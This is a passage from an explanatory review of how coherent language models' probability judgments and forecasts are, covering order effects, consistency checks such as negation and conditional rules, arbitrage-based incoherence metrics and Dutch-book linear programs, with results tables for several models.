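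They caution that the shift does not necessarily mean that the model's beliefs depend on order. A language model processes text from left to right, so the two sentences produce different activations, and nothing in the model's training requires the parts that a probe uses to match. The probe's design adds to this concern, because its training favours activations from the last two tokens of a sentence, which belong to P in "x and P" and to x in "P and x". Swapping the statements therefore changes which one the probe reads most directly.

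Some of the change could also come from fitting two separate probes. Training two probes on different samples of "x and P" sentences would show how much the estimates differ when the order stays the same. The comparison can also miss changes in the probability of the conjunction, because the conditional probability is a ratio. If the swap halved both TT and TF in the example above, the conditional probability would still be 0.86, but the probability that both statements are true would fall from 0.60 to 0.30.

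The researchers' main method avoids the choice of order by using sentences of the form "Given x, P". If x is not false, they count such a sentence as true when P is true and as false when P is false. In all other cases, they count it as neither. Because "P is true and x is not false" is a conjunction, the monotonicity rule implies that the sentence cannot have a higher probability of being true than P alone. Depending on the model and domain, 2.1% to 13.4% of pairs broke the rule, by an average of 0.03 to 0.11.

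Full coherence requires three more inequalities, and in no model and domain did more than 0.206% of pairs satisfy all four. Most of these failures were small. Dies and colleagues measured how far the nine probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" would have to move, as a root mean square, to reach the nearest coherent set. The median across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words. An invented example shows how a pair can fail the exact test and still be close to coherent:

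| | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| x | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "Given x, P" | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

"Given x, P" can be false only if P is false, so its probability of being false should be at most 0.01, but it is 0.03. It can be neither true nor false only if P is neither or x is false, so its probability of being neither should be at most 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, but it is 0.05. The pair breaks two inequalities, but its probabilities are only about 0.01 from the nearest coherent set.

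The small distances are weak evidence that the models themselves are nearly coherent. The researchers labelled the training sentences by the same rules that the coherence test uses, so training makes the probe more likely to pass. The probe also classifies P as true in every pair, so the probabilities it gives for P being false or neither are often small, which limits the size of the violations. A simpler probe generally gave larger distances for the same models, so the result depends on the choice of probe. The distances also don't measure the effect of the order of the parts, because x comes first in every sentence.

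### Phrases with a usual order

Familiarity is one possible source of order effects. English speakers write "men and women" more often than "women and men", and a model trained on their text will assign the more common order a higher probability. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, measured such preferences for 75 pairs of concepts in eight languages, or 600 word pairs. For each of six open models, they divided the string probability of one order by the sum of the probabilities of both orders. If a model assigns "men and women" four times the probability of "women and men", the score for "men and women" is 0.8. They compared these scores with the frequency of each order in large collections of web text.

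The models were better at identifying the more common order than at estimating how strongly writers prefer it. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could partly predict from the activations how strongly writers favor one order of a word pair, with a rank correlation of 0.58. When Yang and colleagues shifted the activations along a direction found by a probe, the model's preferences between the two orders changed.

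If a model represents how usual an order is, this could affect a truth probe or a first-token probability. Yang and colleagues did not test this, because they measured how likely a phrase is as text, not how likely a claim is to be true. An unusual order can also suggest a different meaning. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of "odds and ends", which is not interchangeable with "ends and odds".

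Most conjunctions in forecasting join whole clauses, which have no customary order. The order of the clauses can still matter, because readers often take "and" to mean "and then". "The chief executive resigned and the share price fell" suggests that the resignation came first and perhaps caused the fall. A model that gives the reversed sentence a different probability may be responding to a real difference in what people mean by it. Custom and sequence probably do not explain the shift that Dies and colleagues found, since facts about the locations of two cities have no usual order and do not happen one after the other.

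Order can also affect reasoning over longer texts. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that rearranging the premises of a logic problem could lower accuracy by more than 30%. The models did best when the premises appeared in the order the proof uses them. This result concerns how easily a model finds a proof, a much more demanding task than processing a sentence with two parts.

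None of these experiments directly shows whether the order of the parts affects verbalized probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths, for example, asked models for the probability of "A and B" but never of "B and A". A direct test would involve asking models for both, many times each, in separate conversations. The events would be unrelated, such as an election result and a month's rainfall, so that the order could not suggest that one happened before the other.

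### The order of the questions

When A and B are separate questions in one conversation, the first answer can influence the second. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) uses a 1997 Gallup poll as an example. In that poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did after being asked the same question about Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Yet the probability that a person gave different answers about the two men was nearly the same in both orders, at 0.221 and 0.225.

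Some models of judgment based on quantum theory predict this equality. Kang proves that a simpler mechanism can produce it as well. Suppose that people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the probabilities of "yes" to each question when it comes first, the two answers differ with probability

(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

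Swapping a and b does not change this value, so the probability that the two answers differ is the same in both orders, even though the share of "yes" answers to each question can change.

Kang then looked for the equality in the first-token probabilities of a small open model, Qwen3-4B. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that they showed little beyond which answer the model preferred. Changing the labels for the two answers also changed several results. With such extreme probabilities, an order effect is likely to appear either as a complete reversal of the answer or not at all, so first-token probabilities can both hide and exaggerate it.

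In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) found large order effects in verbalized probabilities. They tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a story about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Within one conversation, the model estimated the chance that the man is the doctor, then did so again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. It also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery, either before or after those two estimates.

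When the questions about percentages came first, Claude gave the updated probability as exactly 100% in all 210 conversations. When they came last, its median answer was 95%. The researchers measured the effect of order on a scale where 0 means neither order tends to give higher answers and 1 means every answer in one order exceeds every answer in the other. The effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people.

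Bayes' rule explains why the first order led to 100%. If the man performed surgery, the chance that he is the doctor is

P(doctor) × P(surgery given doctor) / [P(doctor) × P(surgery given doctor) + P(nurse) × P(surgery given nurse)].

Both models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%. The last term is then zero and the result is 100%, whatever the other numbers are. An answer of 95% is more cautious, but it contradicts the 0% the model gives later. Asking about the percentages first made Claude's answers more coherent, probably because it could use the 0% already in the conversation.

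In a second story, about a pilot and a flight attendant, the order of the questions again changed both models' answers, but not people's. These shifts are not syntactic artifacts in the strict sense, because the wording of each question stayed the same while the text the model had already written before answering it changed.

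## Checking forecasters with sets of related questions

Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until 2035. To evaluate a model sooner, researchers often backtest it, asking it about past events that happened after its training data ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how the answers leak into such tests. A search limited to pages from before 6 January 2021 may return an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College that is relevant to the query only because of what happened that day. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a company shuts down in 2024, the press writes little about it in 2025, so a program that turns 2025 articles into questions will rarely ask about it. Because of such leaks, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, does not treat backtests as conclusive evidence that models match the best human forecasters.

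Anyone can check forecasts for coherence without waiting for the outcomes. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its negation a 70% chance, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because they should add up to 100%.

### Finding errors without knowing the answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this kind of test for systems whose individual decisions people cannot verify. Each check compares answers to questions whose logical relation a person can confirm. Argentina cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong but does not show which.

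Their first test case was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). So a very strong system can still make occasional large errors that a novice can recognize.

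Fluri and colleagues wrote four checks for forecasting and applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers took the median answer from several runs. Some questions were negated without the word "not". For example, one pair asked whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and whether half or less will be.

| Check | What counts as a strong violation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
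|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The total misses 1 by more than 0.2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings differ by more than 0.2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity: a total such as the number of people who have climbed Everest cannot fall | The forecasts have a rank correlation with the year below 0.6 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | The two products differ by more than 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

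GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this to suggest that complex checks may still reveal errors as models improve. But their measure for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the rule's two products, so a difference of only 0.04 scores 0.2, which counts as a strong violation. A negation pair has to be off by five times as much to count as one, so the rates are hard to compare.

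To see how much of the incoherence was random, the researchers asked the models the same question four times. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in the paraphrase test. They also told GPT-4 to write the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But those of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%, so a model that passes one check may still fail the others.

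### The ten checks

Paleka and colleagues expanded the method to ten checks and gave them a common unit. In this table, A, B and C are forecasting questions.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), where B is a rewording of A |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A implies B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
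| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

In one example of the expected-evidence check, A is that the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and B is that the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026. The overall chance of A must equal the average of its chances with and without a Democratic win, weighted by how likely each result is.

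The economist Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that such checks test only some of the requirements of coherence. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election that can have only one winner. For every pair of candidates, it gives a 0% chance that both win and a 100% chance that one or the other wins. These numbers pass every check on two candidates, but three mutually exclusive events cannot each have a probability of 50%. Finding this error requires examining all the forecasts together, which a linear program can do.

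### Arbitrage profit with a logarithmic market maker

A Dutch book shows that credences are incoherent, but its profit is a poor measure of how incoherent they are. If the forecaster keeps trading at fixed prices, a bettor can repeat the same bets and win any amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the forecasts as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, which changes its price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of A from p₀ to p₁ receives

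ln p₁ − ln p₀ if A is true, and

ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if A is false.

For example, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.18 if A is true and loses 0.22 if it is false. The arbitrage profit of a set of forecasts is the largest total profit a trader can guarantee by choosing new prices, whichever logically possible outcome occurs.

For a negation pair, let a be the forecast for A and b the forecast for "not A". The trader moves the two prices to x and 1 − x, which sum to 1. The trader's total profit is then

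ln(x / a) + ln(x / (1 − b)) if A is true, and

ln((1 − x) / (1 − a)) + ln((1 − x) / b) if A is false.

Raising x increases the first total and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. That happens when the log-odds of x are halfway between the log-odds of a and those of 1 − b, the probability of A that the forecast for "not A" implies. Putting this x into either expression gives

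arbitrage profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If the forecasts are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for "not A", the trader moves the price of A to 0.449 and the price of "not A" to 0.551. If A is true, the trader loses 0.106 on the first market and gains 0.117 on the second. If A is false, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. Either way, the trader makes a net gain of about 0.01.

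Forecasts of 0.89 for A and 0.01 for "not A" also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but their arbitrage profit is 0.057 because the odds they imply are further apart. The first forecast puts the odds of A at about 8 to 1 and the second puts them at 99 to 1, while the pair 0.5 and 0.6 gives odds of 1 to 1 and 2 to 3. The larger score is reasonable because, for someone who insures against rare disasters, the gap between a 1% risk and an 11% risk matters more than the gap between 50% and 60%.

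The same formula works for paraphrases if the second forecast replaces 1 − b. It also works for the conditional check, which compares the product P(A) × P(B given A) with the stated P(A and B). A forecaster that answers 50% to everything has an arbitrage profit of 0.069 on this check. For most of the other checks, Paleka and colleagues find the best prices numerically.

### The frequentist metric

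Even a well-informed forecaster can give slightly incoherent answers if each one contains some random error. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster with an accurate simulator of the world that runs the simulator n times for each question and reports how often the event occurs. If the true probability is p, these reports have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n). The frequentist metric compares the size of a violation with this kind of noise. For negation, it is

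|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are certain. The researchers set n at 400 and count a violation only if it falls outside the range that would contain 99% of the simulated forecaster's errors. This gives a threshold of 2.58 / √400, or 0.129. Around 50%, the total may then miss 1 by about nine points. If the forecasts are near 99% and 1%, it may miss by only about two.

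For the arbitrage profit, the threshold is 0.01, the score of the pair 0.5 and 0.6. These are the scores of four pairs, the last of which is Gemini-2.5-Pro's forecast for a blockade of Taiwan:

| A | Not A | Total | Arbitrage profit | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.23 | 0.079 | 0.398 |

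For small violations of the negation rule, the arbitrage profit is about half the square of the frequentist metric. The two thresholds therefore give similar failure rates, but a few large violations have much more influence on the average arbitrage profit.

Paleka and colleagues set the tolerance by convention. They chose n = 400 to match the arbitrage threshold on simple examples, and did not estimate how much any model's answers vary. A model whose answers to the same question vary by 15 points will often fail the check even if its average answers are coherent. Li and colleagues avoided this problem with Jev by repeating every question and measuring the noise directly.

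### How the questions are made

Paleka and colleagues took 242 base questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, choosing ones that resolved between May and August 2024. They used another 1,000 that language models had written from news articles published in July and August 2024. Articles usually report things that happened, so most questions based on them would have the answer "yes". To balance this, GPT-4o changed the names in them, for example turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. A model with internet access then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5%. A separate set of 900 questions resolves by the end of 2028.

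GPT-4o then combined the base questions into sets for each check. Every combined question has to include the full criteria for deciding the answer, because the forecaster sees it alone. The instructions warn against wordings such as "Will P happen or will Q happen?", which can sound like a request to choose between the two. They suggest "Will either of the following occur: (a) … (b) …?" instead. This removes the ambiguity but makes the combined question look different from the base questions. If a model gives lower probabilities to questions formatted as lists, the checks will record incoherence caused by the format.

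Most pairs of questions make strange combinations, so GPT-4o scored 2,000 possible combinations from 0 to 10 for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring ones for each check. The instructions give Donald Trump's election and US economic growth as an example of a sensible pair, and Trump's election and the men's deadlift record as an example of a senseless one.

In a final step, GPT-4o verified that the questions in each set have the intended logical relation. One example in its instructions is a pair of questions about whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050 and whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by then. The first seems to imply the second, but this depends on the world's population in 2050, so the verifier should reject the pair.

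The forecasters answered each question in a separate query. Some models wrote only a number between 0 and 1. Others reasoned first, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the number from their replies. All the results are therefore verbalized probabilities. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, 500 for each check.

### Faulty questions that look like incoherent forecasts

A consistency check measures the forecaster only if the questions have the logical relation it assumes, which is easy to get wrong when the resolution criteria are long. Paleka and colleagues print a market question titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but under its criteria, a landing up to 31 December 2030 counts. Suppose a coherent forecaster gives a landing by the end of 2029 a 5% chance and a landing by the end of 2030 a 12% chance. It follows the criteria and answers 12% to the original question.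 If the generated negation uses the deadline in the title, the forecaster answers 95% to the negation. The total is 107% and the arbitrage profit is 0.016, so the pair counts as a violation although the forecaster has made no mistake.

The same criteria require the astronauts to leave their spacecraft and walk on Mars. If the negated question is only whether SpaceX will fail to land anyone, a landing without a walk makes the answer to both questions "no", so coherent probabilities for the pair would sum to less than 1. A paraphrase can also go wrong by dropping a condition that seems minor.

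Fluri and colleagues checked their generated questions by hand but conceded that they might have missed some faulty ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests how many faults a model can miss. Its paraphrases passed checks by GPT-4.1-mini and a second model that tests whether two sentences imply each other. People then judged about 1,250 pairs, and agreement that the two questions had exactly the same meaning ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. If the same share of the forecasting questions were faulty, the faults could explain at most eight percentage points of a failure rate. Long resolution criteria probably cause more faults than short questions do, but not enough to explain failure rates above 50%.

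Faulty questions can distort comparisons between models even when they are rare. If two questions that are supposed to match have different deadlines, the check penalizes a forecaster that accounts for the difference and gives different answers, but not one that overlooks it. Another risk is that GPT-4o wrote the combined questions, verified them and was also one of the forecasters. If it mistakes a faulty negation for a correct one, the pair passes verification, and GPT-4o may make the same mistake when forecasting and appear coherent. Having people review a random sample of question sets for each check, then recalculating the results without the faulty sets, would show how much these problems affect the results.

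### How often the 2024 models failed

The forecasters used models from 2024, now several generations old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models. These are the shares of question sets with an arbitrage profit of at least 0.01 for three of the forecasters. GPT-4o-mini gave only a number, while the other two reasoned first.

| Check | o1-mini, market questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
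|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 75% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 88% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 54% | 85% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 27% | 35% |

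Many incoherent answers satisfy the conditions for "consequence" and "and", because both conditions are inequalities. The low rates for these relations therefore do not mean that the models handled them better.

On the news questions, GPT-4o-mini failed fewer negation and paraphrase checks than o1-mini, although o1-mini was the stronger reasoner. But GPT-4o-mini did much worse on the "but" check and the two conditional checks, the three that a forecaster would fail by answering 50% to everything. A pull towards 50%, as in the theories of Costello and Watts and of Zhu and colleagues, could produce this pattern. In those theories, errors cancel on average in the negation and and-or checks but add up in the "but" check. The results for o1-mini don't fit as well, since it failed the and-or and "but" checks about equally often. It may instead have reasoned differently about each question, which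 would make all of its answers less consistent.

### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Because the market and news questions had known outcomes, Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's incoherence with its Brier score. Lower scores are better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage, market | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, market | Frequentist, news |
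|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
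| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The conditional check predicts accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation check, which is the simplest and the one most studies of syntactic artifacts use, predicts accuracy on the market questions but not on the news questions. The "or" check has little relation to accuracy on either set.

These correlations come from only 14 forecasters for the market questions and 12 for the news questions. Several are the same model with and without reasoning, or two versions of GPT-4o. Even if all 12 were independent, a correlation of −0.36 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.77 to 0.27, so it does not show that forecasters who are more coherent on negations make worse forecasts. The conditional check's correlation of 0.71 would have an interval from about 0.23 to 0.91. The researchers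 also left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including them would have made the correlations look stronger.

A larger difficulty is that more capable models tend to do better at everything. To gauge this, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting. The correlation was 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Average arbitrage profit predicted accuracy only slightly better, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. The frequentist average did better, at 0.85 and 0.66, perhaps because a few extreme violations influence it less. Brier scores also depend on how recent a model's training data is, which need not affect its coherence.

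The pull towards 50% could also explain part of the pattern. On the news questions, a forecaster that answered 50% to everything would fail exactly the three checks with the highest arbitrage correlations, and would have a poor Brier score. The conditional checks may therefore predict accuracy because they detect forecasts that stay too close to 50%, while such forecasts score well on the negation and paraphrase checks. One could test this by measuring each forecaster's average distance from 50% and seeing whether the conditional checks still predict accuracy among forecasters with similar distances.

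More recently, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) also linked coherence with accuracy. It used one-day stock forecasts and a different measure of guaranteed profit, and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score across 15 models. This comparison is also between models, so general ability could again explain much of the correlation. Neither result shows that an individual forecast is more likely to be right if it is coherent with the model's other answers. Both also concern events at most months away, whereas consistency checks are mainly meant to assess forecasts about more distant events.

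### Later results on the 2028 questions

The 2028 questions have no known answers for a model to memorize, so they should stay useful longer than an ordinary benchmark. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran all ten checks on these questions in December 2025, testing Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after training it to forecast. The training used reinforcement learning on about 52,000 open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. It rewarded accuracy and good probabilities, but not coherence.

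| Check | Average arbitrage profit before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| And-or | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Chained conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| All checks together | 0.031 | 0.026 |

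Before training, Qwen3-8B's overall average was close to the 0.029 that Paleka and colleagues had measured for GPT-4o. Training made the model more coherent on nine of the ten checks but increased its arbitrage profit on negation by 46%. The frequentist metric for negation also rose, from 0.198 to 0.271. The overall average improved by 15%, so reporting it alone would hide the worse results on negation.

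Chandak and colleagues do not explain the exception. One possible cause is that open-ended questions have many possible answers, so the model's best guess is often wrong and it learns to state lower probabilities. In one of their examples, its confidence in a wrong guess about US tariffs falls from 85% to about 30% during training. If the model did the same on yes-or-no questions, it would lower its probabilities for both a statement and its negation, and their total would fall below 1. The published figures show only the size of the violations, so the first step would be to check whether the totals are above or below 1.

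The 2028 questions are also becoming easier for newer models. GPT-4o wrote them as if the date were October 2024, and some of the events have since happened. A model whose training data includes the result of the 2026 midterm elections can answer a question about control of the House with near certainty. Answers near 0 or 1 leave little room for incoherence, so a newer model could score better than GPT-4o just because it knows more of the answers. A fair comparison would use only questions whose answers none of the compared models already know.

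## Searching a full set of forecasts for a guaranteed profit

Checks on pairs of questions can miss incoherence that involves a whole set of forecasts. In the earlier example of three candidates with a 50% chance each, the model also gave every pair a 100% chance of including the winner, so by its forecasts a $1 contract on each pair is worth the full $1. A bettor who sells all three contracts at that price collects $3 and pays out at most $2, because the winner belongs to only two of the three pairs.

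In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar use a computer to find the most profitable combination of such bets against any set of forecasts. They found a guaranteed profit against all 15 models they tested, and its size depended heavily on how they asked the questions.

### Events and basic outcomes

The method starts with a list of basic outcomes, which are the most specific outcomes needed to describe every event in a set. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on the next trading day. They divided the return by the standard deviation of the previous 60 daily returns and split the possible results into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. The scaled return will fall in exactly one range, so the four ranges are the basic outcomes.

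Every event is then a set of ranges, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such sets. Excluding the empty set and the full set leaves 14 events: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. The complement of each event is also among the 14.

The number of basic outcomes grows quickly. Two stocks have 4² = 16, four trading days have 4⁴ = 256, and 30 unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a billion. Dragonevskiy notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) that checking the coherence of arbitrary statements is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of statements grows. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by choosing events with few basic outcomes.

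### Finding the best bet

The bettor chooses a stake for each event. A stake of b on an event with a stated probability of p costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The bettor's profit in a basic outcome is therefore the sum, over all events, of

b × (1 − p) if the event happens in that outcome, and

b × (0 − p) if it does not.

The computer searches for the stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible. Ignoring minus signs, the stakes must add up to at most 1, because without a limit the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. Each profit is a sum of stakes multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

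The result is the arbitrage profit per unit staked. By de Finetti's theorem, it is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent. Andrews notes that a model with a score of zero would therefore pass every other coherence test of the same answers. The pair 0.50 and 0.60 gets the same score as the pair 0.89 and 0.01, because both totals differ from 1 by 0.10. The logarithmic measure of Paleka and colleagues gives the two pairs different scores.

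Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the method with an unusually incoherent set of answers. The model gave a return between −1 and 0 a probability of 0.4000, a return between 0 and 1 a probability of 0.3833, and a return between −1 and 1 a probability of 0.8167. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to 0.7833. The bettor buys the two narrow ranges and sells the wide one. With contracts that pay $100, the profits are:

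| Return | −1 to 0, bought for $40.00 | 0 to 1, bought for $38.33 | −1 to 1, sold for $81.67 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | −$40.00 | −$38.33 | +$81.67 | +$3.34 |
| −1 to 0 | +$60.00 | −$38.33 | −$18.33 | +$3.34 |
| 0 to 1 | −$40.00 | +$61.67 | −$18.33 | +$3.34 |
| 1 or more | −$40.00 | −$38.33 | +$81.67 | +$3.34 |

The three stakes total $300, so the profit per unit staked is 3.34 / 300, or 0.0111.

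These probabilities are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, rounded to four decimal places. The prompt listed 60 past returns, so the model probably counted how many fell in each range. The first two counts should add up to the third, but 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. If the model did count, the incoherence in this example comes from a miscount rather than from conflicting beliefs about the stock.

### Why the profit equals the largest adjustment

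The arbitrage profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. It is the smallest number t such that changing each forecast by at most t can make the set coherent. In the example, moving each forecast by 0.0111 turns 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 into 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which satisfy the equation apart from rounding. Smaller moves would not close the gap of 0.0334. Moves of at most 0.01, for example, would shrink it by at most 0.03.

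To see why this holds for any set of forecasts, imagine a game between the bettor and an opponent. The bettor picks the stakes and the opponent picks a coherent set of probabilities. The bettor then receives the average profit under those probabilities, which is the sum over all events of

stake × (opponent's probability − stated probability).

If the bettor goes first, the opponent puts all the probability on the basic outcome that is worst for the bettor. The most the bettor can then get is the guaranteed profit. If the opponent goes first, the bettor stakes everything on the forecast that differs most from the opponent's probability and receives that difference. The opponent therefore picks the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest maximum difference from the forecasts, and the bettor receives the distance. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of play doesn't affect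 the bettor's payoff in this game, so the guaranteed profit equals the distance.

A profit of 0.01 means at least one forecast must move by one percentage point. Gemini-2.5-Pro's probabilities for a blockade of Taiwan, 0.35 and 0.88, give a profit of 0.115, because both must fall by 11.5 points.

The link between profit and distance predates language models, and the type of distance depends on how the stakes are limited. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a 2015 proof by De Bona and Finger that if the limit applies to each bet separately, the profit equals the sum of the adjustments instead of the largest adjustment. In the stock example, that sum is 0.0334. The same paper notes that Andrews and Sarkar do not establish a link between their measure and calibration.

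### Results for 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days at random between August and December 2025, and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 "stock-days". Each prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns with their dates but withheld the company's name. The model gave one verbalized probability per session, to four decimal places.

Every prompt also told the model that it was a probabilistic forecaster. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed, because it is not clear that a model should give the same probabilities when it plays different roles.

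The main model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released just before the sample period, so its training data could not contain the returns. Early trials had also suggested that it was unusually coherent. It answered every question five times, and the researchers averaged the profits from the five rounds. The other 14 models answered each question once.

GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts allowed the lowest average guaranteed profit, at 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was below 0.001 on 52 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on only six. Rounding to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it does not explain the average. Mistral Small 3.2's forecasts allowed the highest average profit, at 0.199. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would allow a profit of 0.25, because its probabilities for the four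 ranges sum to 2.

The 13 models in between included newer and more capable ones, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so some of the difference between models may come from how much they reasoned.

Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in arbitrage profit, but only 32 differed significantly in Brier score. The rankings by profit and by Brier score were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

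The subject of the forecasts helps explain both results. Someone who knows nothing about a stock and gives each range a 25% chance is coherent and has a Brier score of 0.214 on these 14 events, whatever the stock does. If returns were normally distributed, a forecaster who knew their distribution would average about 0.205, an improvement of only about 0.009. Incoherence can make a larger difference. The forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25, so it would lower its score by 0.036 on every stock-day by switching to 25% per range. The correlation between coherence and accuracy may therefore be weaker for questions where some models know much more than others.

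### Logically linked events

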